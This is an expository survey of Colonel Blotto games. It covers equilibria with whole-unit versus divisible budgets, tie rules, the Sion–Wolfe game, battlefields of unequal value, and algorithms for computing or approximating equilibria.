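*Waging simple wars* (Macdonell and Mastronardi, 2015) describes all the equilibria of every two-battlefield game with divisible budgets. When the battlefields are equally valuable, both players spend their whole budgets and r is not 0, the amount each player sends to the first battlefield is equally likely to fall in any of N intervals. For j from 0 to N − 1, the weaker player's intervals run from jd to jd + r, and the stronger player's lie strictly between jd + r and (j + 1)d. Any other amount earns less than the game's value against at least one of the opponent's optimal strategies.

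With budgets of 5 and 3, the gap is 2 and r is 1. The weaker player sends either 0 to 1 or 2 to 3 units to the first battlefield, so he always puts at least two of his three units on one battlefield. The stronger player sends either 1 to 2 or 3 to 4 units to the first battlefield.

Within these stretches the players have a lot of freedom, but each must meet one condition on the excess, which is how far an amount lies above jd. For the stronger player, the chance that the excess is above any given level must not rise as j rises, or gaps would open between his windows. For the weaker player, that chance must not fall, or his hiding places would come too close together. *Colonel Blotto game with varied troop count*, a blog post on the paper's graphical method, draws the two budgets as diagonal lines and the stretches as triangles below them.

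When d divides A, r is 0 and the weaker player's stretches shrink to single points. With budgets of 3 and 2, the weaker player's only optimal strategy is to send the first battlefield 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability. The stronger player still has infinitely many optimal strategies, and some now include whole numbers. For example, he can send the first battlefield 1/2, 1, 2 or 5/2 units with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. He can't guarantee himself 1/3 with whole numbers alone, as the integer game below shows.

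### The value in whole units

Dziubiński credits Liang and co-authors (2023) with finding the value of every integer game on two battlefields. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also mention a 2022 solution by Leopold Aspect and Ewerhart. The values below use N, d and r as before.

| Condition | Integer value | Divisible value |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1, A even | 1/A | 1/A |
| d = 1, A odd | 1/(A + 1) | 1/A |
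| d at least 2, r at most d − 2 | 1/N | 1/N |
| d at least 2, r = d − 1 | halfway between 1/N and 1/(N + 1) | 1/N |

The weaker player can always carry out an optimal continuous strategy in whole units, because it uses allocations of 0, d, 2d and so on to the first battlefield. The stronger player needs a number p strictly between r and d, and a whole one exists only if r is at most d − 2. With budgets of 7 and 4, the gap d is 3 and r is 1, so p = 2 works. The stronger player chooses (2,5) or (5,2) with equal probability and gets the full value of 1/2.

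With budgets of 5 and 3, p would have to lie strictly between 1 and 2. The stronger player instead plays (1,4) and (4,1) with probability 1/3 each, and (2,3) and (3,2) with probability 1/6 each. The weaker player plays (0,3) and (3,0) with probability 1/3 each, and (1,2) and (2,1) with probability 1/6 each. Both strategies give exactly 5/12, halfway between 1/2 and 1/3.

If the budgets are unequal, splitting every unit in half always gives an integer game on two battlefields exactly the divisible value. Halving the units doubles both d and r, and since r was at most d − 1, the new r is at most the new d minus 2. With three battlefields, (4,3;3) approaches its divisible value only gradually as the units get smaller.

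Dziubiński gives explicit strategies for games in which the weaker player has half the stronger player's budget, or half a unit less than that. For these games, the earlier solution gives only conditions a strategy must satisfy.

### Three units against two

In the table of payoffs for (3,2;2) near the beginning, the stronger player guarantees himself 1/4 by tossing a coin between (2,1) and (1,2). The weaker player can keep him from earning more by tossing a coin between (2,0) and (0,2). Each of the four rows has 1/2 in one of those columns and 0 in the other, so every allocation by the stronger player earns 1/4 on average. The integer value is therefore 1/4, compared with a divisible value of 1/3.

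The weaker player's continuous strategy, which plays (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) with equal probability, would still hold the stronger player to 1/3 in whole units. But the weaker player can do better, because an opponent restricted to whole units can't win both battlefields against a whole-unit allocation. The stronger player's continuous strategy uses half-units, with allocations such as (1/2, 5/2), (3/2, 3/2) and (5/2, 1/2). Doubling both budgets, to (6,4;2), turns these into (1,5), (3,3) and (5,1), and the value is 1/3.

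Only one of the players might be able to divide his units, and whether this helps him depends on the game.

| Who can divide | (3,2;2) | (4,3;2) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the stronger | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Only the weaker | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Both | 1/3 | 1/4 |

When both players in (4,3;2) must use whole units, the stronger player can get 1/4 by tossing a coin between (1,3) and (3,1). But an opponent who can divide his budget can play (1.5, 1.5) against this and always win a battlefield. The stronger player, still limited to whole units, then has to make all five of his allocations equally likely, which guarantees 1/5. The weaker player can prevent him from getting more by playing (0,3) and (3,0) with probability 2/5 each and (1.5, 1.5) with probability 1/5. Comparing the game in whole units with the game where both players can divide doesn't show this difference, because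 the value is 1/4 in both.

### An exact grid equilibrium that fails

Small units give the right value, but an equilibrium in very small units need not be nearly an equilibrium of the divisible game. Bichler and Ghosh give a counterexample in which the players have 3q and 2q units, where q is any whole number from 3 up. Increasing q makes each unit a smaller part of the budget. Both budgets are always whole numbers of units, so no error comes from rounding them.

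The weaker player sends 0, q or 2q units to the first battlefield with equal probability. The stronger player sends q − 1 units there with probability 1/3, q + 1 with probability 1/6, 2q with probability 1/3 and 2q + 1 with probability 1/6.

The weaker player's strategy is optimal even with divisible budgets. His three hiding places are q apart, the width of the window, so the stronger player can get no more than 1/3 against this strategy, whether or not he divides his units. The stronger player's strategy guarantees him 1/3 against every whole-number reply, so the two strategies are an exact equilibrium of the grid game.

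But if the weaker player sends q − 1/2 units to the first battlefield, the stronger player's payoff drops to 1/6. The weaker player gains 1/6 in net payoff, or 1/12 of the total value, whatever the value of q. With q = 3, the budgets are 9 and 6 and the reply is (2.5, 3.5). The table gives the stronger player's payoff against this reply and the two nearest replies in whole units.

| Stronger player's allocation | Probability | against (2,4) | against (3,3) | against (2.5, 3.5) |
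|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,7) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (4,5) | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6,3) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (7,2) | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The weaker player would like to beat the 2 in (2,7) on the first battlefield and the 3 in (6,3) on the second. In whole units this takes 3 + 4 = 7 units, and he has 6, so he has to accept a tie with one of them. With half-units it takes 2.5 + 3.5 = 6, so he can beat both numbers. In general he has to beat q − 1 on one battlefield and q on the other, which add up to 2q − 1, one unit less than his budget. A player with a divisible budget can split the spare unit between the two battlefields, but on a grid he needs two spare steps, one for each battlefield. Making the steps smaller for both players does not help, because the spare amount is still only one step.

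The weaker player gains only a tiny amount of ground, but he gains it against allocations that the stronger player uses two-thirds of the time, which explains the size of the loss. In the divisible game, a player can avoid this by spreading his amounts out or by keeping them away from the edges of the opponent's reach. In the window picture, the strategy is weak strictly between q − 1 and q, where the only window covering the points is the one for q + 1, which the stronger player uses a sixth of the time. At q − 1 and q themselves, the edge of another window makes up the difference, and the grid has no points in between.

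### Another grid equilibrium that survives

The stronger player has other optimal strategies on the same grid. If q is at least 4, he can send the first battlefield q − 1, 2q − 2 or 3q − 3 units with equal probability. For q = 4, with budgets of 12 and 8, the allocations are (3,9), (6,6) and (9,3), and their windows run from −1 to 3, from 2 to 6 and from 5 to 9. The windows overlap, so every number from 0 to 8, whole or not, lies strictly inside at least one of them. The strategy therefore guarantees 1/3 against any opponent, and it forms an exact equilibrium with the weaker player's strategy in both the grid game and the divisible game.

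For q = 2 or 3 the last of these windows does not reach past 2q. The stronger player can instead send 1, q + 1 or 2q + 1 units with equal probability, which is Gross and Wagner's solution with p = 1. These windows touch only at their endpoints. If the weaker player chooses a number where two of them meet, the stronger player ties one battlefield with probability 2/3 instead of winning both with probability 1/3. With ties split equally, this also comes to 1/3.

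So the grid game has the right value from q = 2 onwards, but only some of the stronger player's equilibrium strategies on the grid still work when units become divisible. A program that solves the grid game may return either kind. Bichler and Ghosh note that a suitable choice among the grid equilibria might work in general, but that this would need its own construction and proof. Their approximation algorithm avoids the problem by checking each strategy against every divisible reply.

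### When the tie rule changes the value

The examples so far split tied battlefields equally. *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games* (2019) uses a more general rule, in which one player gets a fixed share of every tied battlefield and the other gets the rest. Equal splitting is a special case of this rule, as is Roberson's rule, which gives the whole battlefield to one of the players. The table compares the 3-to-2 game under equal splitting and under the two rules that give every tied battlefield to the same player.

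| Who wins ties | (3,2;2) | (6,4;2) | (9,6;2) | (12,8;2) | Divisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger player | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Split equally | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The weaker player | 0 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The tie rule determines whether the edges of the window count. If the stronger player wins ties, two windows of width d cover everything from 0 to 2d, and he gets 1/2. If he loses ties, he needs overlapping windows, and with a divisible budget three are enough. In (9,6;2), a window without its edges contains only two whole numbers. The weaker player has seven possible amounts, from 0 to 6, so the stronger player needs four windows. In (3,2;2), a window without its edges contains no whole numbers, so he can never win both battlefields.

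Tie rules often make no difference in the divisible game. On two battlefields, they matter exactly when B/d is a whole number. A stronger player who wins ties needs B/d windows, rounded up, while one who doesn't needs the smallest whole number greater than B/d. These numbers differ only when B/d is whole, which happens exactly at the budget ratios 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, where the value jumps. Budgets of 3 and 2 are one such case, but if the stronger player had 3.01 units, all three rules would give him 1/2 in the divisible game.

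Other rules for ties can make the game no longer zero-sum. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, a tied battlefield counts as lost for both players. If each player has two units for two battlefields, every allocation is equally good when ties are split equally. Under the experiment's rule, the players want to avoid choosing the same allocation, because then neither wins anything.

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski show that the uniform strategy, here (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0) with equal probability, is still an equilibrium, in which each player wins 2/3 of a battlefield on average. It survives because every amount a player might send has the same chance of a tie, so the tie rule lowers all his payoffs equally. There is also an equilibrium in which one player always plays (2,0) and the other always plays (1,1), since each wins one battlefield and neither can do better by switching. The two equilibria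 give different payoffs, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

### A gap in the existence proofs

When ties are split equally, an equilibrium exists on two battlefields because Gross and Wagner's strategies achieve the value exactly. For more battlefields, earlier papers cite either Dasgupta and Maskin's existence theorem or one that Philip Reny published in 1999. Bichler and Ghosh show, using only two battlefields, that Blotto games can violate the conditions of both theorems.

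Let the budgets be 3 and 1. Suppose the stronger player plays (1, 2) and the weaker player plays (1, 0). They tie on the first battlefield and the stronger player wins the second, so the weaker player gets a quarter of the total value. Both theorems require, roughly, that a player can secure almost his current payoff even if the opponent's strategy shifts slightly. The weaker player cannot do this, because if the stronger player moves to (1.01, 1.99), both amounts exceed the weaker player's whole budget, and the weaker player gets nothing whatever he does.

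The theorems do not apply to the game in this example, but it still has an obvious equilibrium, in which the stronger player plays (1.5, 1.5) and wins everything.

Bichler and Ghosh therefore prove directly that the divisible game has a value for any budgets and any battlefield values. They start from an arbitrary allocation by the stronger player and add small random amounts that cancel out across battlefields. Where he would have tied with a positive amount, he now wins about half the time, which is worth the same as an equal split. If the random amounts are small enough, his wins and losses elsewhere don't change. He then sends no exact amount with positive probability, so his payoff varies continuously with the weaker player's strategy. The existence of a value follows from a version of the minimax theorem that requires continuity in only one player's strategy. The proof does not give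 optimal strategies, and in general it could not, since (5,3;3) has a value but no exact equilibrium.

### A close relative without a value

A small change to the 3-to-2 game leaves it without even a value. In *Finite approximations of the Sion-Wolfe game*, Aspect and Ewerhart study a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957. We can read it as the divisible game (3,2;2) in which the stronger player must keep one of his three units on the second battlefield, so he can send at most two to the first.

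This matters when the weaker player plays (2,0). The stronger player can no longer send 2.01 to the first battlefield, so he can at best tie there by sending exactly 2. The random shifts in Bichler and Ghosh's proof do not work here, because he can only shift downwards, and then he loses the battlefield.

*Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, the journal version of the same paper, restates the optimal strategies. In the units used here, the weaker player sends 0, 1 or 2 units to the first battlefield with equal probability, which holds the stronger player to 1/3. The stronger player sends it 1/2, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which guarantees him only 2/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither player can do better, so the two guarantees never meet. (On their scale, which measures the other player's payoff, they are 1/3 and 3/7.)

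The gap arises because the players compete over amounts just below 1. To beat a weaker player who sends either nothing or slightly less than 1 unit to the first battlefield, the stronger player wants to send something between that larger amount and 1. A player who knows how close the other has come to 1 can go closer. When amounts are restricted to a grid, the player with finer steps has this advantage.

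| Stronger player's step | Weaker player's step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/7 |

If both players use the same step, the value stays at 3/10 no matter how small the step is. In the ordinary game (3,2;2), by contrast, the stronger player gets 1/3 if he can use half-units, whatever steps his opponent uses.

Aspect and Ewerhart found that, as the grids become finer, the value can converge to a number inside the gap between the two guarantees, on its edge or even outside it. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) extends the notion of a randomised strategy so that the Sion–Wolfe game has equilibria, which are limits of equilibria on finite grids. The equilibrium reached still depends on the grids, and the paper concludes that a game with infinitely many choices is not fully specified until one says which large finite sets it stands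 for.

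## Battlefields of unequal value, and rounded continuous strategies in large games

In most of the games so far, every battlefield counts the same, but in an election or an advertising campaign, some prizes are worth far more than others. Suppose the K battlefields have values v₁, …, v_K that add up to 1 and are the same for both players. Dividing both budgets by the stronger player's budget, A, gives him 1 and the weaker player b = B/A. (Here b is no longer an average per battlefield.) The net payoff is now the total value won minus the total value lost.

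General Lotto remains easy to solve. The stronger player draws his amount for battlefield i uniformly from 0 to 2v_i. The weaker player sends nothing with probability 1 − b and otherwise draws from the same distribution. The stronger player sends v_i on average and the weaker player bv_i, so their totals average 1 and b.

Any two strategies that have these marginals and never exceed the budgets form an equilibrium of the continuous Blotto game. Bichler and Ghosh give a short proof. If the weaker player sends y to battlefield i, he wins it with probability at most y/(2v_i), so he takes at most v_i × y/(2v_i) = y/2 there on average. This bound doesn't depend on v_i, so his total is at most b/2 however he divides his budget. If the stronger player sends x, he wins with probability at most (1 − b) + bx/(2v_i), which is worth at most (1 − b)v_i + bx/2. His total is therefore at most 1 − b + b/2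 = 1 − b/2. The two limits add up to 1, the total value, so each player gets exactly his limit when both use these strategies. The stronger player's net payoff is 1 − b, or 1 − B/A, however the value is spread over the battlefields.

### When a coupling exists

Perchet and colleagues show that both players have couplings with these marginals if and only if no battlefield is worth more than b/2. The condition is necessary because the weaker player has a budget of only b and sometimes sends nearly 2v_i to battlefield i. To prove it is sufficient, they adapt a theorem by Bin Wang and Ruodu Wang about random amounts with a constant sum. With K equal battlefields, the condition becomes b ≥ 2/K, which is the balanced range of Roberson's solution.

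With four battlefields worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the draws go up to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If b = 0.9, the limit on a battlefield's worth is 0.45. All four are below it, so the couplings exist and the value of the game is 0.1. If b = 0.7, the limit is 0.35 and the first battlefield exceeds it. The weaker player would have to send that battlefield more than his whole budget with probability 0.7 × 0.1/0.8, or about 9%. The stronger player can still carry out his strategy, so the value is at least 0.3, but finding it exactly requires methods that do not fix the marginals in advance.

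Earlier solutions needed more symmetry. *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game* (Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, 2014) solved games with at least three battlefields of each value. Each player gives every group of equal battlefields a fixed share of his budget and then plays Roberson's strategy within the group. If three battlefields are worth 2/9 each and three are worth 1/9 each, this method requires b > 2/3. Allowing players to move resources between the groups lowers the requirement to b ≥ 4/9.

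For equal budgets, the condition is that no battlefield is worth more than half the total. Gross in 1950 and Jean-François Laslier in 2002 sorted the battlefields into three groups and drew a triangle whose side lengths are the groups' total values. In the example, the sides could be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The player uses the hemisphere method to pick a point in the triangle's inscribed circle. If the circle has radius r, the point's distance from each side is uniform between 0 and 2r. He sends each battlefield its value times the point's distance from its group's side, divided by r, which is uniform between 0 and 2v_i. The amounts always add up to 1, by the same area argument as for the equilateral triangle. Caroline Thomas's construction, published in 2018, instead uses an irregular polygon with one side for each battlefield.

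A sphere also gives a solution to the game for three players with equal budgets. If a point is uniform on a sphere of radius 1, the squares of its three coordinates sum to 1, and each square is at most x with probability √x. After rescaling, this is the distribution in the three-candidate Lotto solution. Boix-Adserà and colleagues extend this to any number of battlefields by rotating the sphere in a higher-dimensional space, provided that no battlefield is worth more than a third of the total value.

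### Building an allocation by grouping

For two players with unequal budgets, the main tool is again to treat several battlefields as one, now splitting each group's total in proportion to the battlefields' values. This is enough for the stronger player in the example. He draws u uniformly from 0 to 1 and sends

(0.8(1 − u), 0.6u, 0.4u, 0.2(1 − u)),

which always adds up to 1. It works because the second and third battlefields are together worth exactly half the total.

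The weaker player, with b = 0.9, must also leave each battlefield empty a tenth of the time. A uniform amount averages half its range, so the ranges he contests must add up to 1.8 on average. All four ranges add up to 2, so the ranges he gives up must add up to 0.2 on average. He chooses at random among the four ways to do this that leave at most one battlefield undecided.

| Probability | Battlefield in doubt | Chance that he contests it |
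|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | first | 3/4 |
| 0.3 | second | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | third | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | fourth | 0 |

Each battlefield is then empty with probability 0.1, for example 0.4 × 1/4 for the first.

The amounts must still be coupled. When the fourth battlefield is empty, the amounts on the other three range up to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and must add up to 0.9. Bichler and Ghosh's formulas give four line segments of allocations. The player picks one segment with the stated probability, then a uniformly random point on it.

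| Probability | One end of the segment | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | (0.8, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.4) |
| 0.15 | (0.8, 0.1, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.4) |
| 0.15 | (0, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.6, 0) |
| 0.10 | (0.5, 0, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.6, 0) |

The amounts at every point on these segments add up to 0.9, and each battlefield's amount is uniform over its range. For instance, the third battlefield's amount runs evenly from 0 to 0.4 on every segment. In the other three cases, merging two battlefields also leaves three amounts to couple.

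Grouping leaves at most four amounts, however many battlefields there are. Perchet and colleagues then couple these amounts approximately, by dividing their ranges into small steps and repeatedly adjusting a table of joint probabilities until its totals are close to the required marginals. Bichler and Ghosh use exact formulas instead. When four amounts remain, they usually split them into two pairs and add a dummy amount to each pair, z to one and d − z to the other. Each set of three then has a fixed total, and because the dummies always sum to d, the four original amounts have a fixed total too. When this is impossible, they treat the case where the problematic amount is zero separately from the case where it is not.

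The time to draw an allocation grows in proportion to the number of battlefields. The strategies form an exact equilibrium if the computer can draw real numbers exactly. With limited precision, the equilibrium is approximate, but every allocation still adds up to exactly the budget.

### When the players disagree about the values

Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, let the players value the same battlefield differently. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because both players can do well if each wins the battlefields he cares about. It can have several equilibria with different payoffs, and a player's equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees him a particular payoff.

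General Lotto with battlefields of unequal value can be solved by giving each player a marginal value for his budget, which is the payoff he would get from one more unit. His value for a battlefield divided by this marginal value is the most he is willing to spend there. On each battlefield, the player with the higher limit draws his spending uniformly from 0 up to the other's limit. The other player draws from the same range but sometimes spends nothing. Any pair of marginal values at which both players spend exactly their budgets gives an equilibrium, and there can be several such pairs.

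In Kovenock and Roberson's example, two players, here called Red and Blue, have equal budgets. Red values 45% of the battlefields nine times as highly as Blue does, Blue values another 45% nine times as highly as Red does, and they agree on the remaining 10%. There are five equilibria. Measured by each player's own valuations, both win 82% of the total value in the symmetric equilibrium. In another, Red wins 93% and Blue 54%, and in a third, Red wins 87% and Blue 76%. The other two are these asymmetric equilibria with the players swapped. The table shows where the budgets go in two of the five.

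| Equilibrium | Player | Red's favourites | Blue's favourites | Agreed battlefields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Red | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Symmetric | Blue | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Best for Red | Red | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Best for Blue's rival, as seen by Blue | Blue | 0.3% | 97% | 3% |

In Red's best equilibrium, he spends two-thirds of his budget on the battlefields he values least. Blue has to spend almost everything to defend them, which leaves Red nearly unopposed elsewhere. Small changes to the budgets and values do not remove the extra equilibria.

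Perchet and colleagues show that an equilibrium of this kind carries over to Blotto if and only if no range extends beyond either player's budget. With 20 battlefields, the smallest number that fits the proportions in the example, all five equilibria carry over. Kovenock and Roberson's own condition, which treats each type of battlefield as a separate Blotto game, would require 260 battlefields for the equilibrium that is best for Red.

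### Draw, rescale and round

In the integer game, the amounts must also be whole numbers. *Efficient Computation of Approximate Equilibria in Discrete Colonel Blotto Games* (Vu, Loiseau and Silva, 2018) gives a method that avoids couplings. The player draws an amount for each battlefield independently from the Lotto marginals, ignoring the budget, then rescales the amounts to add up to the budget. He rounds the running totals to whole numbers and sends each battlefield the difference between its rounded total and the previous one.

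Suppose a player has 10 units for the four battlefields above and draws 0.55, 0.425, 0.175 and 0.1. These add up to 1.25, so he rescales them to 4.4, 3.4, 1.4 and 0.8 units. He then rounds the running totals 4.4, 7.8, 9.2 and 10 to 4, 8, 9 and 10, and the differences between successive totals, starting from 0, give the allocation (4,4,1,1). Rounding each amount separately would give (4,3,1,1) and leave one unit unspent.

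A weaker player who draws zero for every battlefield draws again. Rescaling always makes the total equal the budget, so the method also works when no exact coupling exists, as with b = 0.7 in the example. The same three researchers later dropped the rounding step and used the method for divisible budgets in *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*. They showed that it still gives approximate equilibria when the players disagree about the values, and in contests where the larger allocation is more likely, but not certain, to win.

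### How large the error is

Vu and colleagues prove that neither player can gain more than a fraction ε of the total value by changing strategy alone. They bound ε by the larger of two terms, one proportional to 1/√K, up to a logarithmic factor, and the other proportional to K/B. Halving this bound therefore takes about four times as many battlefields and eight times as many units. The result assumes that the ratio of the budgets is fixed and that the battlefields' values, before they are scaled to add up to 1, stay between fixed limits. The bound grows as the budgets or the values become more unequal.

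The 1/√K term comes from rescaling. When the players agree on the values and can divide their budgets, a direct calculation gives a sharper and more concrete bound. Suppose the weaker player sends y to battlefield i. He wins it if the stronger player's draw there is less than y/(1 − y) times the sum of his other draws. That draw is uniform from 0 to 2v_i and the others add up to 1 − v_i on average, so the weaker player wins with probability at most

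(1 − v_i)/(2v_i) × y/(1 − y),

or 1 if that is smaller. The smaller of the two is never more than y(1 + v_i)/(2v_i), so he takes at most y/2 + yv_i/2, compared with y/2 against the exact marginals. In total he gains at most b/2 times the value of the largest battlefield. The same argument shows that the stronger player gains at most 1 − b/2 times that value against the weaker player's rescaled strategy. The two regrets therefore add up to at most the value of the largest battlefield, which is 1% of the total with a hundred equal battlefields.

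The rescaled strategy's error is noticeable when there are few battlefields. Suppose the budgets are equal and there are three battlefields of equal value. An opponent can put half his budget on each of two of them. On each of these, the rescaled strategy beats him only if its draw there is larger than its other two draws combined, which has probability 1/6. He therefore wins 5/3 battlefields on average, a net payoff of 1/9 of the total value.

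The K/B term comes from rounding. Rounding the running totals changes each amount by at most one unit, so it helps the opponent no more than giving them an extra unit on every battlefield would. With 100 equally valued battlefields and 10,000 units a side, rescaling and rounding together let neither player gain more than about 2% of the total value.

If the number of units per battlefield stays small, however, adding battlefields does not remove the error. Suppose both players average two units on a very large number of equal battlefields. Rescaling hardly matters, and rounding the first player's continuous strategy gives each battlefield 0 or 4 units with probability 1/8 each and 1, 2 or 3 units with probability 1/4 each. An opponent who sends 3 units to two-thirds of the battlefields and nothing to the rest gets a net payoff of 2/3 × 1/2 − 1/3 × 7/8 = 1/24, whereas Hart's exact strategy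 would hold the opponent to 0. The loss is larger if the opponent averages only one unit, because sending 3 units to a third of the battlefields cuts the first player's payoff from 1/2 to 5/12.

Vu and colleagues also show how to measure the actual error in a particular game. Because the payoff depends only on the marginals, a program can find the opponent's best reply by going through the battlefields one at a time and recording the best payoff for each number of units spent so far. The running time grows in proportion to A²K. They report that in their numerical tests the rounded strategies came close to equilibrium even with moderate numbers of battlefields. An exact algorithm they used for comparison took more than a day on games with 45 battlefields and 75 units.

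### Whole-unit solutions without rounding

Some integer games have exact solutions of the same kind. In an appendix, Perchet and colleagues prove that the whole-number uniform couplings used for (6,6;3) also exist when the upper limits differ between battlefields, provided that the limits add up to an even number and the continuous versions can be coupled.

They apply this to equal battlefields and conclude that Hart's Lotto strategies solve the integer game whenever B is even and A and K are both even or both odd. In (7,4;3), for example, the stronger player plays (3,3,1) with probability 2/3 and (5,1,1) with probability 1/3, the weaker player plays (4,0,0) with probability 2/3 and (2,2,0) with probability 1/3, and both assign their piles to battlefields at random. The value is 11/27. The theorem as stated has no lower limit on B, but it needs one. The game (9,2;3) meets its conditions,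 and the stronger player wins every battlefield with (3,3,3), while the Lotto value is 7/9. Dziubiński's later results include such limits.

The coupling rule also helps when values are unequal. If the stronger player has 10 units and the battlefields are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their fair shares are 4, 3, 2 and 1 units. He can send each battlefield a random odd number of units below twice its share: 1, 3, 5 or 7 to the first, 1, 3 or 5 to the second, 1 or 3 to the third, and always 1 to the fourth. An opponent who sends y whole units to battlefield i then earns at most y/10 − v_i there, the same bound as against the continuous strategy. The opponent's total is at most B/10 − 1, so the stronger player guarantees 1 − B/10.

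| Allocation | (7,1,1,1) | (1,5,3,1) | (5,3,1,1) | (3,3,3,1) | (5,1,3,1) | (3,5,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

A weaker player with 8 units can match this by leaving each battlefield empty with probability 1/5 and otherwise using the same odd numbers. He plays (7,0,0,1), (0,5,3,0) and (5,1,1,1) with probability 1/5 each, (3,3,1,1) and (1,3,3,1) with probability 2/15 each, and (3,1,3,1) and (1,5,1,1) with probability 1/15 each. The value is therefore exactly 0.2, as with divisible budgets.

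With 9 units, the weaker player cannot do the same. He would need to contest 3.6 battlefields on average, but he can contest at most three, because odd amounts add up to 9 only over an odd number of battlefields. The stronger player can still guarantee 0.1, and the weaker player can do at least as well as with 8 units, so the value lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The continuous value is 0.1, so restricting both players to whole units does not hurt the stronger player in this game and may help him.

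## Integer games solved by computer, and what they say about the continuous game

Many integer games, such as 10 units against 9 on unequal battlefields, have no known formula for their solution. In principle a computer can solve any of them, because a finite zero-sum game can be written as a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity (here the guaranteed payoff) subject to linear constraints. The obvious program has one variable for each of the player's allocations and one constraint for each of the opponent's, so with 100 units on ten battlefields it has 4,263,421,511,271 variables.

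### Marginals instead of allocations

*From Duels to Battlefields* (Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2019) gave the first method that solves every integer game in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the numbers of units and battlefields.

The method works with marginals because the payoff depends only on them. For 100 units on ten battlefields, the marginals are 10 × 101 = 1,010 probabilities, one for each number of units from 0 to 100 on each battlefield. It is difficult to tell which sets of 1,010 probabilities come from a strategy that spends exactly 100 units on every draw. Linear constraints can describe the valid sets, but there are again far too many constraints to list.

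Ahmadinejad and colleagues therefore use the ellipsoid method, which does not need the list. It tests one candidate solution at a time and needs only one constraint that the candidate violates, if there is one. They show that finding such a constraint reduces to a simpler task. Each number of units sent to each battlefield is given a weight, and the task is to find the allocation with the smallest total weight. A program can do this one battlefield at a time, just as it finds the best reply to a rounded strategy. Solving the same task also lets them turn the final marginals back into a strategy, which in this example mixes at most 1,011 allocations.

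The method works with any payoff table for each battlefield, as long as one player's gain is the other's loss. It therefore covers battlefields of unequal value and rules that give ties to one player.

### An allocation as a path

Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, estimate that this method takes about N¹²K⁴ steps for N units on K battlefields, or about 10²⁸ steps for 100 units on ten battlefields. They replaced it with a single linear program that ordinary software can solve.

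A network with K + 1 columns of points can represent every way to divide N units among K battlefields. Each point stands for the number of units the player has spent so far, and moving along a link to the next column means sending units to a battlefield. With three units on three battlefields, the allocation (0,1,2) is the path through the totals 0, 0, 1 and 3. The allocations correspond one-to-one with the paths from 0 to N.

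A randomised strategy then becomes a flow, which gives each link the probability that the player uses it. The constraints on a flow are short to write down, because whatever enters a point must leave it. To turn a flow back into a strategy, the program picks any path with positive flow, plays that allocation with probability equal to the smallest flow on the path, subtracts this amount from each link on the path, and repeats. Each round empties at least one link, so the process ends.

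The flow leaves out some of the coupling. For example, the two strategies described earlier that send two of four units to each pair of battlefields have the same flow, because in both the player has always spent two units after the second battlefield. This doesn't matter for the program, since the two strategies have the same marginals.

The program also minimizes the opponent's payoff from his best reply. In the opponent's own network, the length of a link is his expected payoff from sending that number of units to that battlefield, so his best reply is the longest path. One variable per point gives the length of the longest path to that point, and the program minimizes the variable for the last point.

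The whole program has on the order of N²K variables and constraints. For 100 units on ten battlefields, one player's network has ten sets of 5,151 links. Behnezhad and colleagues also prove that no linear program for the general problem can be smaller by more than a constant factor. They consider the links that assign more than half the units to one battlefield. There are about N²K/8 of these links, and each needs its own constraint because no allocation can use two of them.

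The bound applies to a description of all possible strategies, so particular games can have much shorter solutions. When the battlefields have equal value, Dziubiński's explicit strategies fit in a table with at most m(m + 1) rows and K columns. For 100 units on ten battlefields, that is at most 1,100 numbers. (He gives the size of the linear program as A²/K, but the theorem has A²K.)

On a two-core processor, the program took about 4 seconds for 20 units a side on ten battlefields. It took 31 seconds for 30 units a side, and more than nine minutes when the number of battlefields rose to twenty.

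### Solving by repeated play

Beaglehole and colleagues approximate an equilibrium without solving a linear program. They simulate two players who play the game many times and favour allocations that would have done well in earlier rounds. Each player chooses an allocation with probability proportional to β raised to the power of that allocation's total past losses, where β is between 0 and 1. If both players do this for long enough, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

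There are again too many allocations, trillions of them, for a player to keep a weight for each. But the loss of an allocation is the sum of its losses on the battlefields, so its weight is a product with one factor for each battlefield. A program can total the weights of all the ways to spend a given number of units on the first few battlefields, then use these totals to draw an allocation one battlefield at a time. Beaglehole and colleagues compute the totals only approximately, without going through every possible budget.

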